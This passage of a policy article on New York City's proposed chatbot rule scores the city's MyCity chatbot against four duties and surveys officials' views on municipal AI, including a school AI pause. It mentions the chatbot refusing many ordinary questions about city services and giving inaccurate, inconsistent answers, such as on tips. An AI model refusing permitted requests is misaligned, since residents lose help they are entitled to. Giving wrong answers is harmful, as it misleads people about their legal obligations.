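The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November and does not appear to have adopted the rule since. NYC DOT, the city's transportation department, estimates that its own rules need 15 to 30 days after a hearing for revisions, legal approval and publication. Rules normally take effect 30 days later. On that schedule, the chatbot rule could take effect in January 2027 at the earliest. Levine said the timing would depend on how many comments the department received, and that companies would then get a transition period.

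### The MyCity chatbot under the proposed rule

The rule would almost certainly not have covered the MyCity chatbot. It relies on the Consumer Protection Law, which concerns the sale, lease, rental or loan of consumer goods or services, and the city provided information for free. Many users were also asking on behalf of a business, not as consumers. But the four duties are a reasonable standard for judging any public chatbot, including the city's own.

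| Duty | The MyCity chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that it is automated | The city's page identified it as an AI chatbot | Pass |
| Offer a person | OTI's description mentions no handover, though users could call 311 | Probable fail |
| Give reasonable and timely help | Most answers took seconds, but it refused many questions about city services | Mixed |
| Avoid irrelevant or incorrect answers | The New York City Comptroller found inaccurate and inconsistent responses | Fail |

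The second result is the least certain, because a phone number on the same website might satisfy a lenient inspector even though the user would have to start again with someone who could not see the conversation. The first result also shows that disclosure achieves little by itself. Everyone who used the MyCity chatbot knew it was a machine, but its answer about tips was still wrong.

The city could apply the same duties to its own chatbots without waiting for this rule, by including them in the GUARD Act's standards. A resident asking about an eviction needs a correct answer at least as much as a customer asking about a refund, and usually can't turn to another government for one. City agencies would also have to pay people to take over difficult conversations, which is probably the main reason they might resist.

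### Views on how much AI the city should use

Mamdani told City & State in April that he does not use ChatGPT or Claude. He has acknowledged that AI lets the administration do things it couldn't before, but has not given examples. In his clearest decision since the shutdown, he announced on 2 September a one-year pause on generative AI for students from 2-K, the program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. The pause affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the public school system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in supervised pilots while the city studies the effects.

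The city is therefore starting with a small trial, which it did not do with the MyCity chatbot. It had been less cautious in schools. Its 2025 list includes a text generator for students and teachers that still ran on GPT-3.5, the model OTI had replaced in the MyCity chatbot a year earlier.

Some officials want the city to use more AI. City Comptroller Mark Levine, whose predecessor published the MyCity audit, told City & State that he expected Mamdani to be open to technology that improves services. He also thinks people recognize AI's weaknesses better if they have used it. Farmer considers AI infrastructure that is "going to stay". A commission that Mamdani convened to review the city's charter argued in July that AI could help the city cut through bureaucracy and free public servants for more important work. That argument is plausible for tasks like sorting photos of potholes but weaker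 for legal advice, which the MyCity chatbot was also supposed to make faster.

Gutiérrez is more doubtful. She said she had not seen a good example of AI being "unapologetically helpful", and that it should support city employees without replacing them. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Julie Swoope of the New York City Democratic Socialists of America, to which Mamdani belongs, objects to putting a profit-making company between residents and their government. Her objection would apply even to an accurate chatbot if it ran on Microsoft's or OpenAI's technology.

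Public Advocate Jumaane Williams, an elected official who acts as a watchdog over city government, takes a position between these. His office acknowledges AI's benefits but calls for guardrails in its report *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). The report's proposals center on transparency, privacy and public education, according to BKReader's *NYC Public Advocate Releases Report on AI Governance*. Hidalgo (2026), in *This week in NYC's #CivicTech*, praised the report's attention to procurement, when the city can still demand test results from a vendor before paying. The Council called all 51 of its members to a hearing on AI's risks on 5 October and invited the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

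City Hall's stated policy is to use AI "only where it demonstrably improves life for New Yorkers". This is a good, demanding standard, but to meet it, agencies would have to measure whether their tools work and publish the results. The form they fill out each year under Local Law 35 still has no question about whether the tools work.
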